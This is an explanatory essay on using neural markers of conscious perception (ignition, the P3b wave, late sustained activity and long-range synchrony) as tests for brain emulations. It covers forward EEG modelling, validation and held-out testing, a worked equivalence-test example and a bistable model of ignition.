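# Neural markers of conscious perception as tests for brain emulations

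## Brain emulations, conscious access and the four proposed markers

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Neuroscientists have spent more than thirty years recording what happens in people's brains when they consciously perceive something, and have found several measurable features, or markers, that tend to accompany conscious perception. Four of the best known are a sudden widespread activation called ignition, a scalp wave called the P3b, activity that outlasts the stimulus, and synchrony between distant brain areas. If someone built an emulation of a human brain, should it show these markers too, and what would it mean if it did or didn't?

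Suppose a word flashes briefly in front of the camera that serves as an emulated person's eyes, and the emulated person reports, "I saw the word." The report alone does little to settle whether the person consciously saw it, because a good copy of a brain has to match the original's behaviour and so would say this whenever the original would have. An investigator can also stop the program and read the state of every simulated neuron at every time step, which nobody can do with a living brain, but still needs to know which activity would indicate conscious perception.

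### What would count as an emulation

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's output, while an emulation produces the same output by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report having none.

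The "chosen level of detail" matters a lot. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, most of which add something to the one before. A model at level 3 tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 adds spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, and the changing states of synapses. Level 5 adds the ion channels, currents and voltages of each cell's membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. Later levels include proteins and single molecules, up to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at the workshop, most attendees thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations would need parts of levels 8 and 9.

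That was an informal poll of a small group almost twenty years ago, and the question is still unsettled. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for brain mapping at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the hope that details below some scale make no difference to what happens above it, much as a programmer can copy a computer's logic without modelling the currents in its chips. If the brain has no such scale, no amount of computing power will turn a model at levels 4 to 6 into an emulation.

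Sandberg and Bostrom also rank degrees of success. A "functional brain emulation" produces generic kinds of brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. An "individual brain emulation" resembles the activity of one particular brain more than that of any other. A "mind emulation", near the top of the ranking, must have the same kind of subjective experience that the original brain would have had. They define this criterion but choose not to examine it because of the conceptual difficulties. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave consciousness out, so the two most detailed plans for building an emulation include no test for the property that many people would care about most.

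One remark in the 2008 roadmap does bear on the markers. Some researchers think that coordinated oscillations bind concepts together in the brain. If so, and if the oscillations arise from low-level properties of neurons, a correct and complete simulation of those properties will produce the oscillations without any engineer designing them in. The same reasoning extends to the other markers, so an emulation should also produce a P3b that nobody programmed.

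### How far the work has got

Work on human brains is at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, that piece contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and proofreaders have fully checked 104 of them. A comparable scan of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Teams have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large computing clusters, but these networks used simplified neurons and did not copy any person's wiring.

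Emulation of small animals is further along. Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist for the nematode worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and models built on the fly's connectome have correctly predicted how some of its feeding and grooming circuits respond. But no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, so modellers have limited data to check their work against. Davy Deng, another researcher in the McGovern Institute's article, points out that scientists have long known the worm's wiring but still haven't managed to emulate its brain activity.

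In 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco neurotechnology firm, said that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and published a video in which the model drives a virtual fly. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a preprint showed that a neural network based on a worm's connectome could also drive a virtual fly's body. A walking virtual fly is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

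Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed a later burst of online demonstrations in which fly connectomes appeared to play video games, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The simplest whole-brain models of this kind give every neuron identical properties, set each connection's strength by its number of synapses, and multiply all the strengths by one constant that the modellers found by trial and error. Synapse counts don't capture how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes to arrive, or how the receiving cell behaves electrically.

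Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a different kind of project, with ten campaigns of brain imaging. The first records people while they watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention and describe what they experienced. Stanford will use the data, which should take five years to collect, to train a predictive model of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether the model is feasible and would be useful. Scanners outside the head cannot resolve single neurons, so a model trained on their output would be a simulation in the sense above, however well it predicted the recordings.

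### Access and experience

When an emulated person says "I saw the word", the word might be available for report, reasoning and the control of action, which is conscious access. There might also be something it is like for the emulated person to see the word, which is phenomenal consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block drew this distinction in the 1990s. An investigator with a complete read-out of the emulation could establish access fairly directly by tracing information about the word from one system to the next. This would establish phenomenal consciousness only if it always occurs together with access.

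Block argues in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011) that people are conscious of more than they can report or think about. In the experiments behind the argument, people see a grid of letters for an instant. They can name only about four, yet many feel that they saw all of them. If a cue picks out one row just after the letters vanish, people can name most of that row, whichever row it is. So the brain briefly holds more letters than the person can report. Block identifies this store, called iconic memory, with visual experience.

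Lionel Naccache, a neurologist and one of the developers of global workspace theory, replies that there is no consciousness to explain beyond access. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* credits him with five objections to Block's distinction. In his view, a report comes at the end of an active process in which the brain interprets the information it has and forms beliefs about it. The conviction of having seen every letter can be one of those beliefs, itself accessed and reportable, and need not reflect a rich experience of each letter. According to the same article, the psychologist Morten Overgaard is more cautious. He holds that overflow is possible in theory, but that existing data do not demonstrate it and that demonstrating it would be very hard.

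Newer data have not settled the dispute over the richness of experience. *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* found that people judged their own performance less accurately when they drew on iconic memory than when they drew on working memory, though still better than chance. Defenders of rich experience can take the above-chance result as evidence for their view and attribute the shortfall to limited self-knowledge, while sceptics can count the shortfall as evidence against it.

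Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) try to dissolve the dispute in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*. They propose that every conscious state must have both access and phenomenal character, so a state with only one of them is unconscious. Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction*, objects that this assumes experience requires access, which Block denies, and that a new definition cannot settle this open question. Phillips seems right about that. The objection does not affect a further point from Mudrik and colleagues that is relevant to emulations, which is that a system could have access to its own internal states, as an AI system might, without having any experience.

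### Comparing seen with missed

Experimenters use the contrastive method to find out what changes in the brain when someone becomes conscious of a stimulus. They hold the stimulus fixed and let the perception vary, by showing a faint image many times at a strength where people see it on some trials and miss it on others. After each trial they ask whether the image was visible, and they then compare brain activity on the seen trials with activity on the missed ones.

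Experimenters can also make people miss things without making them faint. Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, give the example of a word shown for 33 milliseconds. People can see it when it appears alone, but not when geometrical shapes come just before and after it. This technique is called masking. Experimenters often make the word visible again by changing the timing of the shapes, which means that the displays with the visible and invisible word are not identical. In another technique, the attentional blink, people miss a target because it comes within a few hundred milliseconds of one they noticed.

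All of this evidence relies on people's reports of what they saw. Dehaene and Changeux defend the use of such reports with a masking experiment that measured each person's threshold in two ways, by asking about visibility and by testing performance on the stimulus. The two thresholds were almost perfectly correlated across people (r² = 0.96).

The recordings come from several kinds of instrument. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but many different arrangements of active tissue could produce the same pattern at the sensors. Intracranial electrodes avoid most of that ambiguity because they sit on or inside the brain and pick up activity from within a few millimetres. Surgeons implant them in people with severe epilepsy to find the source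 of the seizures, so they choose the sites for medical reasons and leave large areas unsampled. Functional MRI covers the whole brain but tracks slow changes in blood oxygen, so it measures the timing of brain activity poorly.

Even a clean difference in brain activity between seen and missed trials is hard to interpret. It might reflect a precondition of the experience, such as the person being more alert or attending to the right spot just before the image appeared. It might be the neural correlate, the activity that goes with the experience itself. Or it might be a consequence, since a person who has seen something goes on to remember it, judge it and prepare to press a button. Averaging more trials does not separate these possibilities, because all three kinds of activity differ reliably between seen and missed trials.

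Attention is hard to separate from conscious access. Dehaene and Changeux wrote in 2011 that attention can act on stimuli that stay unconscious, and that in simple displays conscious access can occur without attentional selection. In a 2026 lecture at the Collège de France, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene still holds that attention can act on unconscious processing but now treats it as necessary for conscious access. If attention is necessary, every comparison between seen and missed stimuli will involve some attention, and the experimenter can at best keep it constant.

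Consequences are a little easier to remove. In a no-report design, the experimenter infers what people perceived without asking them to respond to the stimulus. Such designs come in three main forms:

- **Inattentional blindness.** People work on a task at the centre of a screen while other images, which they do not expect, appear around it. Many fail to notice them. The experimenter then tells them about the images and runs the same displays again, still with the task at the centre, so that people now see the images but have no use for them.
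- **Involuntary signs.** Some eye movements and changes in pupil size follow what a person perceives. The experimenter reads perception off these while the person simply watches.
- **Varying strength.** The experimenter shows stimuli below and above the person's threshold, and assumes that people see the stronger ones more often.

Each form of no-report design has a drawback. Telling people about the images also changes what they attend to. Inferring perception from people's eyes requires first establishing the link between the two, normally by collecting reports. Stronger stimuli produce more brain activity whether or not anyone sees them, so researchers usually compare the results with those of a matching experiment with reports. None of the three forms stops people from silently noting "there was a face". When a brain signal vanishes in a no-report design, researchers usually conclude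 that it came from the reporting, though a signal can also become too weak for scalp sensors to detect.

Block describes a deeper version of the problem in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*. Researchers look for the brain basis of experience by starting from cases where people confidently report having an experience. The machinery that makes a report possible is present in all of these cases, so it is unclear how researchers could tell whether it is part of the experience or only accompanies it in the cases they study.

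### The four markers

Ignition is a sudden, all-or-none spread of activity through many connected brain areas that occurs when a stimulus passes a threshold. When a subject misses the stimulus, activity in sensory areas fades instead of spreading.

The P3b is a positive voltage over the top and back of the scalp that starts about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. In 2011, Dehaene and Changeux judged it the most consistent sign of visibility in scalp recordings.

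Late sustained activity is stimulus-related activity that continues beyond about 300 milliseconds. It can go on after the stimulus ends, which suggests a link with working memory, the ability to keep something in mind.

Long-range synchrony is a consistent timing relation between the rhythms of distant brain areas. In his lecture, Dehaene calls it a reliable signature of consciousness when it occurs in the beta band, at roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second.

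The four markers are less independent than listing them separately suggests. Researchers who favour workspace theory regard them as measurements of a single event made with different instruments. If they are right, finding all four would be weaker evidence than four independent findings.

### Where and when consciousness arises

According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections ignites and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. These neurons are densest in prefrontal, parietal, temporal and cingulate cortex. An early wave of processing is unconscious, and conscious access comes with a later wave. Conscious access can lag well behind the stimulus and need not last as long.

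**Recurrent processing theory**, developed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, places consciousness earlier in processing and further back in the brain than workspace theory does. On this account, signals sweep forward through the sensory areas, and experience arises when those areas begin to send signals back to one another. Frontal activity and report come later, if at all. The two theories differ most on strong but unattended stimuli, which produce strong activity and local feedback in sensory cortex but which people do not report. Dehaene classes these stimuli as preconscious, while Lamme and Block suspect that people experience them without access.

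According to **higher-order theories**, a perceptual state is conscious when another state in the same brain represents it or points to it. Proponents often look for that second state in prefrontal cortex, though versions of the theory differ. The second state needs a sensory representation to refer to, but the basic idea does not require a particular delay or a brain-wide broadcast.

According to **integrated information theory**, consciousness is the integrated cause-effect structure of a physical system, which depends on how the system's parts constrain one another. Supporters of the theory expect to find this structure mainly in the back of the cortex, with activity there lasting as long as the experience. If a person looks at a face for a second and a half, these supporters predict a pattern that lasts the whole time, while workspace theorists predict a short burst in frontal and parietal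 areas when the face appears and another when it disappears.

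## How a brain signal could be measured in an emulation

Because an emulation has no scalp to put electrodes on, an investigator who wants to compare it with a person's EEG has to use the stored states of its simulated cells to calculate the voltages that electrodes would have recorded. This can be done with a forward model, which predicts a sensor's signal from simulated neural currents. Neuroscientists have used forward models for decades, and the physics behind them is much better established than most of the science an emulation would need.

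### From synapses to electrodes

A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. When an excitatory synapse on a dendrite opens, positive charge flows into the cell at that point. The current runs along the inside of the dendrite, leaves through the membrane somewhere else and returns through the fluid outside. Inflow and outflow cancel over the whole cell, but they happen in different places, so the cell looks like a very small battery from a distance. Physicists call this a current dipole.

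Hagen, Næss and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity*, describe LFPy 2.0, an open-source tool that calculates an EEG from simulated neurons in three steps:

1. A simulator divides each neuron into short compartments and computes the current Iₙ(t) that crosses the membrane of compartment n at time t.
2. The tool multiplies each current by the position rₙ of its compartment and adds up the results: p(t) = Σ rₙ Iₙ(t). The sum p(t) is the dipole moment, which has a size and a direction. If 100 picoamperes enter at one point and leave 0.3 millimetres away, the dipole moment is current times distance, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ ampere-metres.
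3. A head model converts dipole moments into scalp voltages. The one built into LFPy treats the head as four nested spheres (brain, cerebrospinal fluid, skull and scalp), each with its own electrical conductivity.

One neuron's dipole is far too weak to detect at the scalp. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have long dendrites that lie side by side, so their dipoles add up when many of these neurons receive input at the same time.

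For a whole brain, the calculation fits in one line:

V(t) = L p(t) + noise

V(t) is the list of voltages at time t, one for each electrode. p(t) is the list of dipole moments for the small patches of tissue in the brain, with three numbers per patch because a dipole can point in any direction. The lead field, L, is a table of weights that describes the head. *Shamo* (2021) defines each weight as the voltage at one electrode due to a dipole of unit strength at one site, pointing along one axis. The noise term covers whatever else the electrodes pick up. *Discovering dynamic functional networks in the human neonatal brain* (2019) assumes that this noise averages zero and is independent from one electrode to the next. This assumption is convenient but unrealistic, since a blink reaches many electrodes at once. It would be better to add noise taken from the person's own recordings.

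The neonatal study used 4,882 sites, so its lead field has 14,646 columns, three for each site. With 64 electrodes it would have 64 rows. A given set of dipoles produces exactly one set of voltages, but 64 voltages are too few to determine thousands of unknown dipole values, which is why researchers struggle to locate the sources of a recorded EEG. Tharayil, Blanco Alonso and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlueRecording* that comparing a model with reconstructed sources has the same difficulty. An investigator can avoid it by comparing the voltages computed from an emulation with recorded voltages.

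A principle called reciprocity reduces the work needed to fill in the table. The modeller simulates passing a current between two electrodes and calculates the electric field it creates throughout the head. The field at any site then gives the voltage that a dipole there would produce between the same two electrodes, so one calculation per electrode pair covers every site in the brain. BlueRecording also includes a dummy electrode that weights all currents equally. It should read almost exactly zero. If it doesn't, the simulation has an error, because the currents within each cell aren't cancelling as they should.

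The weights depend on the shape of the head and the thickness of the skull, so they differ between people. *Exploring Brain Networks Using Noninvasive Electrophysiological Measurements* (2026) describes how modellers use a person's own MRI scan to build a head model with separate tissues. An emulation would need a head model of the original person, even though the emulated person may not have a head.

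Other sensors need other formulas. An electrode inside the brain is too close to the neurons for the dipole approximation, so LFPy adds up the contribution of each compartment, weighted by its distance from the electrode. Magnetic fields can be calculated from the same dipole moments. Functional MRI is harder to simulate because it measures blood oxygen. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019) reported that nobody had yet established how the activity of single neurons is linked to that signal.

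### A trial run on rat cortex

When an experimenter flicks a young rat's whisker, an electrode over the touch area of its cortex records a positive peak and then a negative one. In *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG*, Tharayil, Isbister and colleagues (2025) simulated about 210,000 neurons from that area, activated the nerve fibres that would carry the signal from the whisker, and calculated the EEG with BlueRecording.

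Both peaks appeared, in roughly the right proportion, but the positive peak came about 5 milliseconds too early and the negative one lasted about three times too long. The amplitude was 0.1 microvolts, far below the 40 to 750 microvolts reported in live rats. The model covered only a small part of the touch area, so the researchers had not expected the amplitude to match and compared only the shapes. To check that the small amplitude was consistent with the rest of the model, they estimated the dipole strength of one column of cortex and multiplied it by the lead field, which gave about 0.0185 microvolts. Seven such columns give 0.13 microvolts, close to the result of the full calculation.

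They also ran a second version of the circuit, using newer anatomical data that placed certain inhibitory synapses closer to the cell bodies. Firing rates hardly changed, but the negative peak grew larger and became a quarter narrower. Two models can therefore have similar firing rates but produce different EEGs, which makes the EEG a useful extra check on an emulation. It also means that a fairly small anatomical error could distort an emulated P3b.

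### What each level of detail can provide

Einevoll and colleagues distinguish network models that average activity over an area, models that treat each spiking neuron as a single point, and models that include neurons' dendrites. These three kinds correspond roughly to levels 3 to 5 of the 2008 roadmap.

| Level of detail | Ignition, late activity and synchrony | P3b | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
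| Area averages | Readable as changes in average activity | Needs an assumed rule linking average activity to dipoles | Single spikes, differences between neurons in the same group, cell shape |
| Spiking point neurons | Readable from spikes | Needs a proxy or a second set of detailed neurons | Where on the cell each current flows |
| Neurons with dendrites | Readable from spikes and membrane currents | Follows from the membrane currents | Chemical signalling and non-neuronal cells, unless the modellers add them |

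A point neuron cannot produce an EEG, because current enters and leaves it at the same place and its dipole moment is therefore zero. In *Computation of the electroencephalogram (EEG) from network models of point neurons*, Martínez-Cañada, Ness and colleagues (2021) ran a network of 5,000 point neurons, passed its activity to a matching set of neurons with realistic dendrites, and computed an EEG from those. They then looked for simple formulas that could predict this EEG from the point neurons alone. Firing rates and membrane voltages predicted it poorly, but a weighted sum of excitatory and inhibitory synaptic currents, each shifted slightly in time, explained 85 to 95 per cent of its variance. The EEG was itself simulated from a single layer in a small patch of cortex, so it is unclear how well the formula would work for a slow wave with contributions from many areas.

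The detailed neurons in that study were not connected to one another and only generated the EEG. An emulation made of point neurons could use the same arrangement to calculate a P3b without affecting what the emulated person thinks or does. Scalp voltage is a by-product in a living head too, so calculating it separately is a fair measurement as long as the underlying activity is right.

A more detailed model is not necessarily more realistic. According to Einevoll and colleagues, even point neurons reproduce recorded spikes very well. Detailed models also need data from the right species, and for a long time modellers of human EEG had to rely on data from rodents and monkeys. In *Next generation Human Neocortical Neurosolver model*, Duecker, Soplata and colleagues (2026) have now tuned a widely available circuit model to recordings from human tissue. The model includes calcium spikes, which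 are electrical events in the dendrites that a point neuron cannot have. Users can separate the contribution of these spikes to the EEG from that of the synapses and cell bodies.

At every level, an investigator could measure ignition in the simulated activity without calculating a sensor signal. But there would be nothing to compare it with, since nobody has recorded every neuron in the original brain. To compare the emulation with the person, the investigator would have to model whichever sensor the person's doctors or experimenters used, calculate the signal it would record, and measure ignition and the other markers in that signal.

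### Simulated voltage and hardware voltage

The computer running the emulation has its own electrical activity, which is unrelated to V(t). When a simulated neuron fires, the stored number for its membrane voltage rises by about 100 millivolts, but the transistors storing that number switch between the same two voltages as they would for a spreadsheet. EEG electrodes placed on the server would pick up its power supply. Moving the emulation to a different type of chip would completely change the hardware signal while leaving the simulated P3b the same. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on the hardware's own causal structure, so its supporters would regard V(t) as the wrong thing to measure.

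The P3b's delay of about 300 milliseconds should also be measured in simulated time, which can differ from real time. If the emulation runs ten times slower than a biological brain, a wave that starts about three seconds after the stimulus in real time still has the expected delay of 300 milliseconds in simulated time.

The hardware and software can still leave traces in the simulated signal. A computer advances a simulation in small time steps. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that steps that are too large can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony, which fades as the steps get smaller. An investigator who finds long-range synchrony in an emulation should therefore repeat the run with a smaller time step. For a similar reason, Einevoll and colleagues recommend running the same model in different simulation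 programs. A marker that appears in only one program probably comes from that program.

### Running the same experiment

To produce a P3b, the emulation has to take part in an experiment, so it needs a way to see the display and respond. Zanichelli and colleagues describe placing a model in a simulated or robotic body, where sensory input drives it and its motor output produces behaviour. The body also supplies hormones and other signals that influence the brain. In the whisker study, the researchers skipped the early stages of sensory processing and fed the simulated cortex spike times based on recordings from live rats. This is reasonable for a piece of cortex, but if someone did the same with an emulated person, using recordings from the original person, the input would already contain part of the response that the emulation was supposed to produce.

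The emulation also has to vary from trial to trial. People see a faint image on only some trials partly because their brains are in a slightly different state each time. An emulation that restarts from an identical state, with no randomness, will either see the image every time or miss it every time, so seen trials can't be compared with missed ones. The variation has to arise inside the simulated brain, from random events at synapses and from ongoing activity, and should be about as large as in the original brain. Adding noise to V(t) at the end would change only the recording.

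An emulation with perfect wiring could still produce no P3b if it were stuck in something like deep sleep. Wakefulness depends on chemicals such as noradrenaline and acetylcholine that adjust the activity of large parts of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models mostly leave out this kind of signalling. Investigators should compare the emulation's resting rhythms with the person's waking EEG before showing it any images.

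The task has to match too, because the P3b changes with what people have to do with the stimulus. Practice complicates the match, since a person gets used to the task over ten sessions and an emulation made afterwards starts with the memory of all ten. Investigators can also reset an emulation after every session, but this would remove the drift in mood and alertness that a person shows from week to week. Letting the emulation run on from one session to the next would make the comparison fairer.

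Mapping a brain at the level of synapses currently requires preserving and slicing it after death, so the MRI scan for the head model and every EEG session must be done beforehand. If someone later thinks of a better experiment, the original person cannot take part.

### Tuned and untuned markers

If an emulation shows a P3b that looks just like the original person's, the match may be a result of how the model was fitted. Every large brain model has adjustable parameters, such as the strengths of its synapses, and modellers often set them by comparing the model's output with recordings. If they used the person's P3b for this, the match shows only that the model was flexible enough to produce the wave. Had the person's P3b been twice as large, the modellers would have adjusted the parameters to produce a larger wave.

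*Human Neocortical Neurosolver (HNN), a new software tool* describes the earlier version of the circuit model that Duecker and colleagues have updated. HNN's users try to fit the output of a ready-made circuit to a recorded EEG wave to find out what could have caused the wave. More than one explanation may fit the same wave. *Methods and considerations for estimating parameters in biophysically detailed neural models* deals with cases where the output of such a circuit does not determine its parameters.

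A marker is much better evidence if the emulation was not tuned to produce it. The modellers build the emulation from anatomy and recordings other than the P3b, fix every parameter, and only then run the P3b experiment. If the wave appears at the right time with the right size, they have made a prediction that could have failed. Statisticians call this a held-out test because the data used to check the model were not used to build it. It is easy to tune a model by accident. A team that builds fifty versions and publishes the one with the best P3b has tuned to the P3b, even if nobody adjusted a parameter to fit it.

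*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes training networks purely to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour, without copying any mechanism, and conjectures that sufficiently accurate ones might be conscious. A human version trained on EEG would show a P3b simply because its training data contained many of them. A P3b in a task unlike any in the training data would be more impressive, but it would still mainly show that the network predicts EEG well.

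Holding back some trials from the same task is only a weak test, as García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, make clear with a very simple system:

dx = [−(ax³ − cx − d) + bu] dt + σ dW

Here x is the state of the system and dx is its change over a short time dt. The numbers a, c and d give the system two stable states. The input from outside is u, and b is how strongly the system responds to it. The last term adds random jitter of strength σ. Without input, u is zero and b drops out of the equation, so a recording at rest, however long, cannot distinguish two brains that differ only in b. And if the system stays near one stable state throughout the recording, a model with only that stable state can fit the data perfectly.

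This matters especially for ignition, which workspace theorists think of as a jump into a second state. An emulation tuned to resting EEG might not have that second state. García Alanis and colleagues trained one model on undisturbed simulated systems and another on simulated systems that received inputs, then adapted both to 20 new systems. With only two to five data points from each new system, the model trained with inputs predicted the responses better. Both models had exact, noise-free data from the simulation, which no brain recording can provide. The advantage may therefore be a different size with real recordings, but the argument about b doesn't depend on its size.

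Investigators can learn more from a test the more it differs from the data used to build the model. They learn least from new trials of a task already in that data, more from a new task, and most from a kind of disturbance the data didn't include, such as a magnetic pulse or a drug.

### How researchers propose to validate emulations

Zanichelli and colleagues say the field lacks standard criteria for judging an emulation. They want modellers to check predictions against held-out neural activity, compare an embodied model's behaviour with the original's, and test how the model responds to controlled disturbances. The first standardised benchmarks for predicting future neural activity are for small animals.

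Linssen and Koene, of the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, come closest to a test plan for an emulated person. Their tests of the network include firing rates, correlations between neurons, synchrony and responses to outside stimuli. Their tests of the mind are mostly existing psychological tests, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, along with questions about personal memories. The emulation should match the original's scores, not beat them, so the emulation of a person with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. Linssen and Koene recommend testing soon after the emulation starts, before life in a computer changes the person. They consider passing every test necessary but not sufficient, and say that nobody knows what scores should count as adequate.

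*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) describes the same gap in a neighbouring field. It argues that models should match the brain's internal processes as well as its behaviour, but the usual measures of similarity to the brain only rank models against one another, so even the top-ranked model may match the brain poorly.

One way to develop firmer standards is to practise on circuits where the right answer is known. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* does this with artificial neural circuits. Contestants receive simulated brain data, try to reconstruct the circuit, and are scored on its structure, behaviour and dynamics. Carboncopies considers the reconstruction's working function the most important part of the evaluation.

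The right tests also depend on what the emulation is for. Koene (2025) argues in *From Structure to Self* that a medical replacement for a whole brain would have to preserve a person's sense of self as well as their abilities, and that people's philosophical views about the mind will influence what they accept as proof. A P3b test could serve as one more held-out measurement in any of these schemes, but it would need a pass mark. Tharayil and colleagues suggest in the BlueRecording paper that simulated recordings may become important for validating models.

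### Setting a pass mark for one person

The figures in this example are invented. Before her death, a woman took part in ten EEG sessions over several months, looking for a faint word in each. The experimenters measured her P3b at one electrode near the top of the head, as the average voltage on trials where she saw the word minus the average on trials where she missed it. Her results ranged from 5.9 to 7.9 microvolts, with a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Her emulation later completed ten sessions of the same task, with the same number of trials and the same analysis. The emulation's mean P3b was 6.2 microvolts, with a standard deviation of 0.60.

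This comparison needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference between the two means is small enough to ignore. The investigators must decide beforehand how small that is. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it checks whether the means differ at all. No copy will be perfect, so every emulation would fail given enough sessions. With very few sessions, almost any emulation would pass because the test would be too weak to detect a difference.

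Her own variation gives them a sensible margin. They choose two of her standard deviations, or about 1.2 microvolts, since roughly 95 per cent of her own sessions should fall within that distance of her mean. The calculation then goes as follows:

- **Difference:** 6.2 − 6.8 = −0.6 microvolts.
- **Standard error of the difference:** √(0.62²/10 + 0.60²/10) ≈ 0.27.
- **90 per cent confidence interval:** −0.6 ± 1.73 × 0.27, or from about −1.07 to −0.13.

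The whole interval lies between −1.2 and +1.2, so the emulation passes at the usual 5 per cent level. The interval is 90 per cent because the test allows a 5 per cent chance of error at each end. An ordinary test would have shown a significant difference, because the interval does not include zero. With the same means and spreads but only three sessions on each side, the interval would run from about −1.66 to 0.46. The ordinary test would then show no significant difference, but the emulation would not pass the equivalence test, because there would be too little data to declare a match.

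A population norm would have been far too loose a test. Suppose that healthy adults average 9 microvolts on this task with a standard deviation of 4, and that anything from 1 to 17 counts as normal. An emulation with a P3b of 12 microvolts would pass, although this woman never produced a P3b close to that size. Passing would show that the emulation resembles a human brain, but not that it resembles hers in particular.

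Her own margin has weaknesses too. A person whose P3b varies a lot gets a wide margin, which makes the test easier for their emulation to pass. Comparing a single amplitude also leaves out the wave's timing and its pattern across the scalp, which need margins of their own. An error in the head model could make every simulated voltage too small. The investigators can check for this by seeing whether an earlier response, such as the one from visual cortex, is too small by the same proportion.

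Giving other people the same test would also be useful. If the investigators took recordings from twenty of the woman's neighbours and half of the recordings fell within 1.2 microvolts of her mean, a pass would be weak evidence that the emulation was a copy of her in particular.

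## Global ignition

Ignition has the most explicit mechanism of the four markers. Workspace theorists claim that the brain responds strongly to things people see, and that near the threshold of perception the same stimulus leads to one of two distinct activity states, with little in between. Mathematicians call such a split a bifurcation. An emulation could have all of a person's wiring and still lack one of the two states, so it helps to know what produces them and how to detect them in a recording.

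### Two stable states and a tipping point

The equation that García Alanis and colleagues used for their artificial system also describes ignition in its simplest form. With a and c set to 1, d set to 0 and the noise left out, it becomes:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is the activity of a network and h is the input it gets from a stimulus. Without a stimulus, x can rest at −1 (quiet), 0 or +1 (ignited). The quiet and ignited states are stable, because x returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is unstable. If x is slightly below 0 it falls to −1, and if it is slightly above 0 it rises to +1, so 0 acts as the threshold.

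A stimulus with h = 1 removes the quiet state, and x starts to climb from −1, reaching 0 after about 1.36 units of time. If the stimulus ends after 1.2 units, x falls back to −1, but if it ends after 1.5 units, x continues to +1 and stays there, just as it would after a much longer stimulus. A stimulus weaker than about 0.38 never ignites this network, however long it lasts, because the quiet state survives. With a little noise, a stimulus that lasts about 1.36 units ignites the network on some trials but not on others.

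In a brain, the ignited state requires neurons that excite one another strongly enough to stay active, and enough inhibition to keep the activity from growing out of control. Many systems with strong positive feedback behave like this, and researchers have applied measures of ignition to language models.

*A Neuronal Network Model Linking Subjective Reports and Objective Physiological Data during Conscious Perception* (Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux, 2003) implements the idea in a network of simulated neurons whose areas form a hierarchy, with signals going up and slower feedback coming down. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) summarises how such a network behaves. A brief input above the threshold activates many distant areas at once, and the activity then reverberates among them. A weaker input spreads briefly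 and dies out, because no self-amplifying loop supports it.

The 2003 model simulated the attentional blink and predicted that people would either see the second of two targets or miss it, with few intermediate experiences. Nicolacoudis (2025) recounts in *Decoding EEG Bifurcation Dynamics Around Visual Detection Threshold in No-Report* that Sergent and Dehaene tested this by asking people to rate the visibility of a word on a 21-point scale. During the blink, people mostly chose the ends of the scale, 0 or 100 per cent.

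### A model of the macaque cortex

A small network can ignite because its designers gave it suitable loops. Earlier large models based on real anatomy could pass a signal forward to frontal cortex but did not show the sustained activity that follows in experiments. *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 40 areas of the macaque cortex that does both.

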